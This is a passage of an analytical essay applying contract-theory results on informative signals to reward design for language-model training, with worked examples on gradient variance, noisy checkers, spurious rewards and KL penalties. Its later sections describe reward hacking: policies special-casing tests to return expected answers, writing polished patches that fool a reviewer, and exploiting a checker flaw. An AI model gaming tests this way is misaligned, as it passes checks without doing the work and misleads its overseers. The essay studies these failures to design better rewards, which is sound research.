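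Under Blackwell's criterion, one set of signals is better than another if adding noise to it produces the other. In 1982 Holmström called it an open question whether this criterion is also necessary in employment problems. It is not, because Xia's condition, which limits payments to between 0 and 1, is less strict and still determines which set is cheaper. Xia also gives two looser comparisons. One allows any payment of zero or more and determines which set is cheaper when workers are risk-neutral and have limited liability. The other also allows negative payments and determines which set can induce more actions, but not the cost of inducing them.

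Xia's condition and the limited-liability comparison are both equivalent to Blackwell's criterion when the measures have no redundant results, meaning that no result's probabilities are a combination of the other results' probabilities. So Blackwell's criterion is too demanding only when some results are redundant or the employer cares about a narrower class of workers.

### When more precision weakens incentives

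The formula for weights always gives a more precise signal more weight. But Chaigneau and colleagues show that, with limited liability, greater precision can make it harder to motivate a worker.

In this model, the worker is risk-neutral and cannot be paid less than zero, and pay cannot rise faster than output. Without the last restriction, a worker could borrow money, add it to output and profit from the difference. The best contract is then a call option, which pays the worker nothing until output reaches a threshold and all output above it. Very high and very low output are the strongest evidence about effort. Since the employer cannot punish low output, the contract rewards only high output.

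Greater precision makes extreme output rarer, which lowers the value of the option in this contract and saves the employer money. It can also raise or lower the worker's gain from effort. In an invented example, care raises average output from 0 to 1, and noise adds or subtracts a fixed amount with equal probability.

| Threshold | Noise | Average pay if careful | Average pay if careless | Gain from care |
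|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | ±0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | ±2 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0 | ±0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A careful worker needs luck to earn anything when the threshold is 2, and a more precise signal makes that luck less likely. If the threshold is 0, careless workers are often paid because of luck, and more precision mostly reduces that undeserved pay. For symmetric noise and two effort levels, Chaigneau and colleagues find that the dividing line between these cases is midway between the average outputs with and without effort, which is 0.5 here. They reach similar conclusions for risk-averse workers, so the effect comes from limited liability.

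The employer can respond to weaker incentives by lowering the threshold, which gives back some of the money saved. More precision never leaves the employer worse off, because an employer who benefited from noise could already have added a lottery to the contract. But ignoring the effect on incentives can greatly overstate the benefit. In one case in the 2014 version, with normal noise of standard deviation 1, average output of 1 under effort and a threshold of 2, it overstates the gain from a small increase in precision by a factor of 10.8.

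Which workers an employer should measure most precisely depends on whether the employer wants a fixed level of effort. If so, a high cost of effort calls for a low threshold, and precision strengthens incentives. On that basis, Chaigneau and colleagues suggest that firms should evaluate chief executives more precisely than rank-and-file managers, which would fit the pattern in relative performance evaluation. The conclusion reverses if the employer also chooses how much effort to ask for. When the cost of effort rises steeply, the employer then settles for less effort, the threshold ends up high relative to average output, and precision weakens incentives.

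Timing also matters, because once the work is done, precision can no longer affect effort and the employer considers only the saving in pay. An employer with a high threshold might want to promise in advance to measure imprecisely, but would later have a reason to break the promise, and a worker who foresaw this would ignore the promise.

### Moving the threshold

When the contract has a threshold, an extra signal can affect pay by moving that threshold. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2022), in *How should performance signals affect contracts?*, find that a signal of bad luck, such as weak industry performance, should lower the threshold. If bad conditions reduce everyone's output by exactly 1, the threshold should fall by 1, which filters out the luck completely.

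A signal can also show how precisely output measures effort. Chaigneau and colleagues find that evidence of high precision, such as low volatility, should lower a high threshold and raise a low one. Raising the threshold slightly saves the employer money whenever output is above it, but weakens the incentive in proportion to the chance that output lands right at it. The threshold should move because the best contract keeps the ratio of these two effects the same whether volatility is high or low.

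Suppose, for example, that noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 in noisy conditions and 1 in calm ones. If the noisy-conditions threshold is 4 above expected output, the calm-conditions threshold should be only about 0.6 above. Output almost never lands 4 above its average in calm conditions, so a threshold there would motivate nobody. If the noisy-conditions threshold is 2 below expected output, the calm-conditions threshold should be about 1.5 below, because output 2 below average is rare in calm conditions and the employer can raise the threshold with little loss of incentive.

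Chaigneau and colleagues also find that a signal of good performance need not lower the threshold. This conflicts with the common practice of letting executives keep more share options when they do well on some measure. They conclude that such measures should change the options' strike price, the share price above which they pay out, and not the number of options.

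## What takes the place of risk aversion in reinforcement learning?

So far, extra signals have saved the employer money because the worker was risk-averse or could not be paid less than zero. If neither is true, the employer does not need them. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, prove that an employer gains nothing by monitoring a risk-neutral worker. A contract that pays the worker x − c, where x is the result and c is a fixed fee, does at least as well as any contract that also depends on the action.

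Suppose, in the bug-fix example, that a patch is worth 10 to the employer if it passes the tests and nothing if it fails. The worker is risk-neutral, care costs them 1, and their next best job is worth 2. The employer lets the worker keep the 10 and charges a fee of 5. A careful worker then gets 8 − 5 − 1 = 2 on average, and a careless one gets 4 − 5 = −1. The employer gets 5 for certain, as much as an employer who could verify care would get. The worker carries all the risk but doesn't mind it, so the employer would gain nothing from a reviewer.

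A policy resembles this worker. Training maximises the average reward, so a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability counts the same as a sure reward of 1. The trainer can also make rewards as negative as they like, so limited liability does not apply. Harris and Raviv assume that both sides can observe the payoff, whereas a trainer often cannot measure what the designer values. But the tests alone already favour careful patches over careless ones, so the case for adding the reviewer seems to disappear.

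### Noise costs samples

A trainer observes the rewards of a limited number of sampled outputs, not the policy's average reward. The trainer uses these rewards to estimate the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the average reward rises as the parameters change. Noisier rewards make the estimate less reliable, so the trainer has to sample more outputs or take smaller steps. The variance of the gradient estimate is therefore the nearest counterpart of the cost of risk. This is an analogy and not part of Holmström's theorem, but the algebra is similar.

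Suppose the policy writes a careful patch with probability p, and training adjusts a single parameter, the logit log(p/(1 − p)). The standard estimate of the gradient from one patch is

g = (r − b)·k

where r is the reward, b is the baseline, and k is 1 − p for a careful patch and −p for a careless one. The trainer doesn't need to know which kind of patch it was, because in a real model the counterpart of k comes from the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. Since k averages zero, subtracting a fixed baseline leaves the average of g unchanged.

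If the policy starts at 50/50, passing the tests earns one point, and the baseline is the average reward of 0.6, then the gradient estimate has a mean of ¼ × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.1. Its square averages ¼ × 0.24 = 0.06, because k² is always ¼ and the reward has a variance of 0.24. Subtracting the squared mean, 0.1², leaves a variance of 0.05. To get a standard error of one-tenth of the gradient, the trainer needs 100 × 0.05/0.1² = 500 patches.

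| Reward | Mean of g | Variance of g | Patches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 0.100 | 0.050 | 500 |
| Tests + random approvals | 0.100 | 0.110 | 1,100 |
| Tests + ½ × noisy copy of the tests | 0.140 | 0.104 | 529 |
| Tests + ½ × reviewer | 0.125 | 0.064 | 412 |
| Tests + 2 × reviewer | 0.200 | 0.280 | 700 |

Each row uses the average reward as its baseline. The random approvals come from a reviewer who approves 60 percent of patches without looking at them. They add independent noise with variance 0.24, so the trainer needs 2.2 times as many patches. The noisy copy is the earlier reviewer who misreports the test result 10 percent of the time. This reviewer strengthens the average gradient, but the added noise outweighs that gain, so the trainer still needs more patches. The real reviewer, at a weight of 0.5, cuts the number of patches needed by about 18 percent.

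That weight is close to the best. Banker and Datar's rule weights each signal by its sensitivity divided by its variance, which gives 0.4/0.20 = 2 for the tests and 0.2/0.23 = 0.87 for the reviewer, so the reviewer's relative weight is 0.43. Each variance is the signal's variance given the action, averaged over the two actions. At any weight above 1.11, training needs more samples with the reviewer than without it.

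The condition for including a signal is also the same as Holmström's. Among all rewards built from the tests and the reviewer, the one that needs the fewest samples depends on them only through the likelihood ratio, so a signal that never changes the ratio has no effect on it. At 50/50, this reward equals the probability that the patch was careful given both signals, which is 0.74 if the patch passes with approval and 0.17 if it fails without it. It needs 410 patches, so the simple weighted sum does almost as well.

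### Luck belongs in the baseline

Adding ten points to every reward does not change the best policy, but it can make that policy much harder to find. Without a baseline, the trainer would need 1,400 patches when the reward is based on the tests alone and 281,400 after adding the ten points. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline reduces both figures to 500.

A baseline can also vary with circumstances that the policy's action does not affect. For example, test-machine breakdowns make one patch in ten fail. The trainer can use a log of these breakdowns to set a baseline of 0 during a breakdown and 2/3, the average pass rate, at other times. A patch that fails because of a breakdown then has no effect on the policy. The mean gradient is still 0.1, but the variance falls to 0.04 and the trainer needs 400 patches. No other way of combining the tests with the log does better.

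The baseline can use the log, even though it is available only after the policy has written the patch, because breakdowns are equally common for careful and careless patches. Counterfactual credit assignment likewise lets the baseline depend on later events if they carry no information about the action. The reviewer's approval does carry such information, so it belongs in the reward. Putting it in the baseline instead, by subtracting half a point for approval, would cut the mean gradient from 0.1 to 0.075, because careful patches are approved more often.

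The difficulty of the prompt is a more common kind of luck. Suppose half the bugs are easy, with careful patches passing every time and careless ones 60 percent of the time, while for hard bugs the rates are 60 and 20 percent. A separate baseline for each kind of bug reduces the number of patches from 500 to 400. Trainers rarely know the difficulty in advance, but they can estimate it by sampling several outputs for the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, turns the reward of output i into an advantage

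Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average)/(group standard deviation)

and uses it in place of r − b. Like the employer's imperfect measure of easiness, the average of a small group is itself noisy. It also includes the output's own reward, which shrinks the mean gradient by a factor of 1 − 1/G for a group of G outputs if the trainer skips the division. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, add that a group gives no gradient at all if every output in it earns the same reward.

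When a task takes several steps, a designer can add rewards along the way without changing the best policy. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each state a value Φ, such as a guess at how close the task is to completion. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, each step earns an extra Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), and over a whole attempt these bonuses add up to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). As long as Φ is the same at the end of every attempt, this total does not depend on what the agent did. A boat that went round in a circle would earn no net bonus, because it would end where it began.

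Shaping can still speed up learning if the trainer credits each step with the rewards that follow it. From any state, the remaining bonuses sum to a constant minus Φ(that state), so shaping works like a separate baseline for each state. If the trainer scores only complete outputs, the bonuses add the same amount to every output for a prompt, so an ordinary baseline removes them.

### Rewards that barely separate the outputs

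The variance of the gradient estimate should be low, but the reward variance can be too low. Reward variance measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores across the outputs that a policy is likely to write. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient nearly vanishes when the reward variance is small. The paper's lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so reducing this variance a thousandfold raises the bound tenfold.

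A reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still give nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives a high score to a single good output. The proof assumes a policy with a separate parameter for each output, which is much simpler than a real language model.

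They also tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a strong reward model standing in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order, and put all the rewards on the same scale. The sixth model was perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models.

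Across the reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data. Accuracy on the policy's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28 with that gain. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In the first couple of passes, training on some imperfect models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models level off sooner and may reverse.

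High reward variance alone isn't enough. In the bug-fix example, the tests' variance of 0.24 consists of 0.04 from the difference between careful and careless patches and 0.20 from noise. Random approvals double the total variance but leave the gradient unchanged. Razin and colleagues found something similar when they compared publicly available reward models. The model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but, because it was inaccurate, not the largest gain in true reward.

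Their theory assumes that the trainer knows the gradient exactly, so sampling noise does not cause the delay they describe. More samples per update would not remove it, although more updates might. They also find that the best reward model depends on the policy, because a model that gives clearly different rewards to one policy's outputs may give nearly equal rewards to another's.

*Informative* has a different meaning in research on reward design. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses it for rewards that speed up a learner's convergence to the best behaviour. In part of this work, an expert who already knows the best policy designs rewards to help a learner find it, and can adapt them to the learner's current policy. These rewards give the learner information about what to do, whereas Holmström's informative signals give the employer information about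 what the worker did. A shaping bonus can therefore be informative in Devidze's sense even if it gives the evaluator no new evidence about the agent's action.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Automatic checkers sometimes reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Let FN and FP be the rates of these two errors, and suppose that they depend only on whether the answer is correct. The average reward for a correct answer then exceeds that for a wrong one by

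J = 1 − FP − FN

instead of by 1. Gupta and Joshi explain that the group average removes the constant part of the error, leaving a learning signal scaled by J. As long as J is positive, training should move in the right direction, only more slowly.

A noisy checker can greatly increase the number of samples the trainer needs. If the checker reverses 20 percent of the test results in the bug-fix example, J is 0.6 and the trainer needs about 1,600 patches instead of 500. If it reverses 40 percent, J is 0.2 and the trainer needs about 15,500. These figures are for estimating a single gradient precisely. A training run makes many small updates, and much of the noise can average out across them.

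Some models cope well with this much noise. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, compared with 75.9 percent under clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent reversed, although J was 0.4. Plesner and colleagues could reverse the rewards in up to 15 percent of whole groups and stay within 2 points of the clean result, but reversing 10 percent of individual rewards lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

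If noise increases the number of samples needed, it should do the most harm when samples are limited. El Mansouri and colleagues trained models for a fixed number of passes, and the models lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Part of that drop may come from their other settings, which included a KL penalty but not GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update.

Under a KL penalty, noise makes the best policy worse even if samples are unlimited, because it scales the reward down by J but leaves the penalty unchanged. In the bug-fix example, with a penalty weight β of 0.2, the best policy is careful 88 percent of the time under accurate tests and 77 percent when the checker reverses 20 percent of results. A designer who knows the error rates can correct for this by multiplying β by J.

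J doesn't capture everything about random errors. Rad and colleagues compared two checkers on code generation, both with a J of 0.3. The one that mostly rejected correct programs led to a score of 16.0, compared with 14.6 for the one that mostly accepted wrong ones and 20.8 for clean tests.

The comparison with noise fails altogether if the policy can learn to cause the error. Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept any wrong answer containing the word "python", and accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a clean checker. Averaging over more samples does not remove such an error, because the reward is higher for the wrong behaviour.

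### Random rewards that improved a model

A coin-toss reward contains no information about the output. In the bug-fix example, it gives a gradient estimate with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.0625, so on average it does not favour care. Yet Shao, Li and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that coin-toss rewards greatly improved one model's maths.

"Spurious Rewards" (Shao et al., 2025) describes training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and giving each answer a reward of 1 with probability one half, regardless of content. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4 percent, compared with a rise of 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Rewarding only answers that matched a chosen wrong answer raised accuracy by 24.1 points. But random rewards generally failed to help Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. On AIME 2025, a competition written after the models'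 training data ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, it did so in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28.0 percent without. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6 percent. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59 percent, nearly half the observed gain. Telling the untrained model to use Python added 15.0 points. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report a gain of 19.4 percent from an irrelevant prompt.

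Researchers still disagree about how random rewards strengthened the habit. In the 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far an update can usefully raise a token's probability, typically to 20 percent above its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, but one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Clipping could therefore reinforce whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are random.

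Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject this explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2 percent of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary update contributed at least 17 times as much as clipping did. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also found gains in a stronger Llama model, and argue that random rewards do less damage when most of a model's answers are correct.

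The formula for the average damage is n(G − n)/G, where n of the G answers in a group are correct. This equals the whole learning signal that accurate rewards would have given, so on average random rewards leave no learning signal, and the formula does not explain why a model should improve. It also gives the same damage for 2 correct answers out of 16 as for 14.

Memorisation is another possible explanation. Gupta and Joshi report that, given 60 percent of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of MATH-500, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that training on such rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Others question the measurements. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a better prompt, since prompting requires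 no training. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it.

In the newest reply, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use freshly generated arithmetic problems, which makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation. They took two versions of an OLMo model from slightly different points in its original training and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Everything else was the same, so the difference must come from the models.

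Individual runs varied widely. When the later version trained on answers written by the earlier one, accuracy in its best run rose from 13.5 to 80.0 percent, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. That pattern would fit updates that change the policy at random and occasionally reach a much better one. The average may have been positive because accuracy that starts at 13.5 percent has much further to rise than to fall.

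None of these explanations requires the coin toss to carry information about the answer, and Mao and colleagues prove that it carries none about whether the answer is correct. Holmström's theorem compares the best contracts for a worker who responds to incentives, and a pure lottery gives such a worker no reason to change their behaviour. A training update alters the policy whether or not the reward is informative, and the result depends on the starting model and the update rule. An improvement after training is therefore weak evidence that a signal is informative. The gain over a random reward is better evidence, and Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting it.

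### What more samples cannot fix

With unlimited samples, the trainer could estimate the gradient exactly from the tests alone, so sampling noise would no longer be a reason to add an informative signal. The reviewer would still make the gradient steeper, but a larger step size would have the same effect on the update. An employer can't average out luck this way within a single contract, because a risk-averse worker must still bear the risk in their own result.

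An added term can also change which behaviour earns the most. Suppose the policy can also write polished patches, which look convincing but involve less care. They pass the tests 70 percent of the time, and the reviewer approves 95 percent of them. On the tests alone, a careful patch earns 0.8 on average and a polished one 0.7. Adding the reviewer at a weight of 0.5 raises the averages to 1.15 and 1.175, so polished patches now earn the most. The reviewer saved samples when the choice was between careful and careless patches, but here more samples only make it more certain that training will favour polished patches.

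## When does the principle fail within contract theory?

The polished patch did harm because it added a third behaviour to a problem that had started with two. Holmström's proof considers only one way of falling short, such as working slightly less hard. It also assumes that the worker has one kind of effort to give and can change the odds of each result only by changing that effort. A heavily trained policy may break all of these assumptions, and economists have studied what happens to the principle without them.

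### Temptations that the signal cannot detect

Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, distinguish two kinds of informativeness. A signal is *locally informative* if it affects the likelihood ratio between the action the employer wants and the action next to it. It is *globally informative* if it affects the likelihood ratio between the action the employer wants and every other action the worker could take. Holmström's theorem needs only local informativeness because it relies on the shortcut that Stole criticises, which assumes that only a small change in effort could tempt the worker.

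In their main example, a manager can invest in a project the firm understands, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a "pie-in-the-sky" project that interests him but will probably fail. The hours he spends in the office are evidence about shirking. But if he gets little pleasure from shirking and a lot from the pet project, a contract that keeps him off the pet project also stops him shirking. Recording his hours then has no value, since he could come to the office every day and work on the pet project. A targeted audit of the investment would provide evidence about both shirking and the pet project.

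The tempting action can also be far from the intended one when there is only one kind of effort. If the chance of a breakthrough rises faster and faster with effort, a worker who gives less than full effort may do best to give none. Chaigneau and colleagues describe a case in which a signal is informative about small changes in effort at almost every level but is still worthless, because it does not distinguish full effort from none.

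In the invented bug-fix example, suppose the policy can also special-case the tests by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. These patches pass 99 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for careful patches and 40 percent for careless ones. The trainer considers adding a style score. Careful and special-cased patches both get good style marks 70 percent of the time, and careless ones 40 percent of the time.

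If good style earns half a point, the average rewards are 1.15 for careful patches, 0.60 for careless ones and 1.34 for special-cased ones. Special-cased patches earn 0.19 more than careful ones, the same gap as without the style score, and the gap stays the same whatever weight style is given. A reward that gave points for style and deducted points for passing would favor careful patches over special-cased ones, but a tidy patch that did nothing would earn even more.

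How much this matters depends on how hard the trainer optimises. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each behaviour's starting share by exp(average reward/β) and rescales the shares to add up to 1. Suppose one patch in a thousand is special-cased at the start and the rest are split evenly between careful and careless. As before, the policy controls only the kind of patch, and chance determines whether it passes.

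| β | Reward | Careful | Careless | Special-cased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Tests | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | Tests + ½ × style | 93.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | Tests | 3.6% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
| 0.02 | Tests + ½ × style | 3.6% | 0.0% | 96.4% |

The style score halves carelessness when the penalty is strong and carelessness is the main problem. It makes no difference when the penalty is weak and special-casing becomes the main problem. A trainer who tested the score in a short, cautious run would wrongly conclude that it helps in the long run.

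A scan for hard-coded answers has the opposite profile. Suppose it flags 60 percent of special-cased patches and 2 percent of all others. Its flags don't distinguish careful from careless work, but deducting a point for each flag lowers the average reward for special-casing to 0.39, compared with 0.78 for careful work. With this deduction, nearly every patch is careful at a β of 0.02.

Chaigneau and colleagues expected global informativeness to guarantee that a signal has value, but found that the guarantee can fail when the contract only just deters several alternative actions. If it only just deters one, a globally informative signal always lowers the employer's cost. In their counterexample, the worker's effort cost is 1 for honest work and 0 for either of two shortcuts. Honest work makes four outcomes equally likely: a good or a bad result, each with signal A or signal B. Each shortcut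 leads to a bad result with probability 5/8. When the result is good, one shortcut produces A twice as often as B, and the other does the reverse.

Paying more for a good result with B and less for one with A would deter the first shortcut but make the second more attractive by exactly the same amount. The best contract therefore doesn't depend on the signal, even though the signal helps distinguish every pair of actions. The two effects are exactly equal only because the shortcuts require the same effort and mirror each other. Almost any small change to the required effort or the probabilities would break the tie, and Chaigneau and colleagues prove that such ties occur only in a set of cases with measure zero.

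They also show that no weaker condition is enough without further assumptions about the worker's preferences. A signal that carries no information about even one alternative action is worthless for a whole range of costs and probabilities. An employer who knows that nobody is tempted by that action can still use the signal. A trainer rarely knows this about a language model, because nobody can list everything it might write, and heavy optimisation can make a very rare behaviour common.

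### Precise measures of part of the job

A worker may also have several tasks. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) builds on two classic results about such jobs. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) proved that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. Baker (1992) showed that incentive pay distorts effort when the performance measure correlates imperfectly with what the employer wants.

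In an invented example, a programmer has ten hours to divide between making the tests pass and keeping the code easy to maintain. The work is worth √h₁ + √h₂ to the employer, where h₁ and h₂ are the hours spent on each. The programmer doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will split them evenly if asked, which makes the work worth 4.47. If the employer starts paying for the hours spent on the tests, which it can measure perfectly, the programmer spends all ten hours on them and the work is worth only 3.16.

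Weighting by sensitivity times precision would give this noiseless measure a very large weight, but the best weight is zero. This does not contradict Holmström's theorem, because a flat wage already produces the ideal split and leaves no agency cost for a signal to reduce. An extra signal never hurts an employer who chooses the whole contract well, since the employer can ignore it, but it can hurt a trainer who gives every informative signal a positive weight.

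When the worker needs some incentive, the employer may have to choose between a precise measure of part of the work and a noisy measure of all of it. Suppose two kinds of effort are equally valuable, so that the employer gains e₁ + e₂, and they cost the worker (e₁² + e₂²)/2. Measure A records e₁ exactly. Measure B records e₁ + e₂ plus noise, and k is the variance of this noise multiplied by the worker's aversion to risk. If pay is linear in the measure, the best contract on A creates a surplus of 1/2, and the best contract on B creates 2/(2 + k), so B is better when k is below 2.

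Multitasking also led economists to look beyond pay. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström describes moving from narrow models of pay for performance to a broader view, in which firms with multitasking employees use nonfinancial instruments extensively.

Wang and Huang apply the multitask model to AI. An output has N dimensions of quality, of which the evaluation covers K, and the agent divides a fixed amount of effort among all N. Dimension i has weight wᵢ for the designer and, if the evaluation covers it, weight rᵢ in the reward. The agent behaves as if its own weight were λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a covered dimension and (1 − λ)wᵢ for an uncovered one, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward drives behaviour instead of the designer's goals. The *distortion index*, Dᵢ, is the agent's weight divided by wᵢ.

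Uncovered dimensions have the lowest index, 1 − λ, and Wang and Huang prove that these dimensions never get more effort than they would in the ideal allocation. In the programmer example, if λ is 0.5 and the reward gives the tests their true weight of 1, the tests get eight hours and maintainability gets two. If λ is 0.9, the tests get 9.9 hours. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium and "not a correctable bug", whatever the training method. They interpret flattery and needlessly long answers as cases in which the reward gives user satisfaction or length too much weight.

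The axioms do not establish that distortion is inevitable. The axiom of finite evaluation requires only that the evaluation have fewer dimensions than quality does. A single score equal to the designer's true objective satisfies this axiom and causes no distortion. The proof relies on the stronger assumption that the reward gives some dimensions no weight.

Wang and Huang anticipate the objection and reply that a single score lets the agent optimise in only one direction and leaves every other direction uncontrolled. But if the score is the true objective, that direction is the right one. Building such a score for complex work may be impossible in practice, but that would be a limit of the evaluators and does not follow from the score having only one dimension.

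The model's fixed budget also matters, because an hour spent on one quality is taken from another. Training might instead teach a policy to reason better and so improve several qualities at once. Wang and Huang accept that such links would reduce the distortion, but argue that some distortion would remain unless every uncovered quality moved perfectly with the covered ones.

The distortion index is also less precise than they claim. With a fixed budget, whether a covered dimension gets too much effort depends on its index relative to the others, not on whether the index is above 1, as they state. Suppose the reward gives the tests a weight of 0.8 and λ is still 0.5. The index for the tests is 0.9, which should mean too little effort, but the tests get 7.6 hours instead of the ideal five. The index still shows which qualities gain or lose most, because the ratio of actual to ideal effort is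 proportional to D² when value depends on the square root of effort.

Wang and Huang also argue that tools make the problem worse. The number of ways in which tools can interact grows with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the covered share of quality falls towards zero. They infer that reward hacking becomes more severe without limit, but their model does not imply this. Suppose all dimensions matter equally, value depends on the square root of effort, λ is 0.5 and the reward gives each covered dimension its true weight. The share of value lost is

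1 − (1 + k)/√(1 + 3k)

where k is now the covered share, K/N. The loss is 5.1 percent when the evaluation covers half the dimensions, peaks at 5.7 percent when it covers a third, and drops to 0.5 percent when it covers a hundredth. With so little covered, the reward has little to pull effort towards, and the agent divides the rest in the right proportions because the model assumes it partly shares the designer's goals. Low coverage would be far more dangerous for an agent with no such goals. Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody rewards, but leave the experiment to future work.

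### Agents that can choose any distribution

Bonham and Riggs-Cragun point out how little freedom agents have in the usual models. In Holmström and Milgrom (1991) and in Feltham and Xie (1994), for instance, the agent can raise the average of a normally distributed measure but cannot change the shape of the distribution. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun (2021), in *Contracting on Aggregated Accounting Estimates*, let the agent choose any distribution at all. The agent's cost is the KL divergence between the chosen distribution f and g, the distribution that would result without incentives. Under a contract that pays s(x) for result x, the agent's best choice is

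f(x) = g(x)·exp(U(s(x)))/Z

where U is the agent's utility from pay and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The employer's best contract then satisfies

1/U′(s(x)) = constant + B(x) − s(x)

where B(x) is what the result is worth to the employer. Holmström's rule has the same left-hand side, but a likelihood ratio on the right. Here the ratio has disappeared, so two results that are worth the same to the employer earn the same pay, whatever else they reveal.

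This happens because a flexible agent can produce the evidence of effort without the effort. In Holmström's model, more effort changes the probabilities of all the results in a fixed pattern, so the employer can reward any result that indicates effort. A flexible agent can make each of those results more likely separately. If the employer paid for a worthless by-product of good work, the agent would produce more of the by-product.

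Often the employer cannot observe x and has to base pay on other signals, y. Pay then depends on the expected value of B(x) given y. A signal is useful if it improves this estimate, so it must be informative about the outcome the employer values rather than about the agent's action. If the employer can observe that outcome, further signals add nothing. In the bug-fix example, the reviewer reduced the agency cost whether the employer valued care itself or only passing tests. With a flexible worker, however, an employer who valued only passing tests would have no use for the reviewer.

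The weights change as well. Suppose shareholders value revenue minus expenses, and revenue is noisier than expenses. Banker and Datar's formula would give revenue less weight than expenses, other things being equal. For a flexible manager, Bonham and Riggs-Cragun find that pay can depend on net income alone, so revenue and expenses get equal weight.

The employer still has to allow for manipulation. In one example, the agent is risk-neutral, and true performance x and its evidence y both start with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ with each other. The best contract pays ρy minus a constant. In response, the agent raises the average of y by ρ but the average of x by only ρ². If ρ is 0.5, the evidence improves by 0.5 and true performance by 0.25. The employer counts only half of y, so it is not misled.

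Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2024), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, reach a similar conclusion for a much wider range of costs. They find that the agent's utility from pay at each result must equal, up to a constant, the marginal cost to the agent of making that result more likely. If a success rate of p costs the agent p², for instance, an employer who wants a rate of 0.8 has to offer a bonus worth 1.6 in utility. This condition leaves the employer no room to adjust pay for informativeness.

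Georgiadis and colleagues also find that pay never falls as output rises, provided that better distributions cost the agent more. Stole's worker earned the least for medium output, so a flexible worker under that contract would turn medium output into low output and earn more for less work. The finding about pay does not carry over directly to KL costs, which also make it costly for the agent to do worse than g. Georgiadis and colleagues acknowledge that their tools do not apply to most versions of Holmström's model, and that real agents may have only limited flexibility.

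### The policy under a KL penalty

A KL penalty gives a policy the same kind of choice. The best policy under the penalty is

policy(o) = start(o)·exp(r(o)/β)/Z

for each output o to a given prompt. Making an output slightly more likely gains r(o) and adds β·[log(policy(o)/start(o)) + 1] to the penalty. At the optimum the difference between these is the same for every output, which gives the formula. It is Bonham and Riggs-Cragun's equation with r/β in place of the utility from pay.

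The trainer's side of the problem is different, because the trainer loses nothing by giving rewards. But if the trainer values output o at v(o) and counts the KL penalty as a real loss, for example because staying close to the starting model preserves its fluency, the best reward is v(o). If the trainer can see only some signals, the best reward is the average of v over the starting policy's outputs with those signals. Training doesn't change this average, because outputs with the same signals get the same reward and so keep the same relative probabilities.

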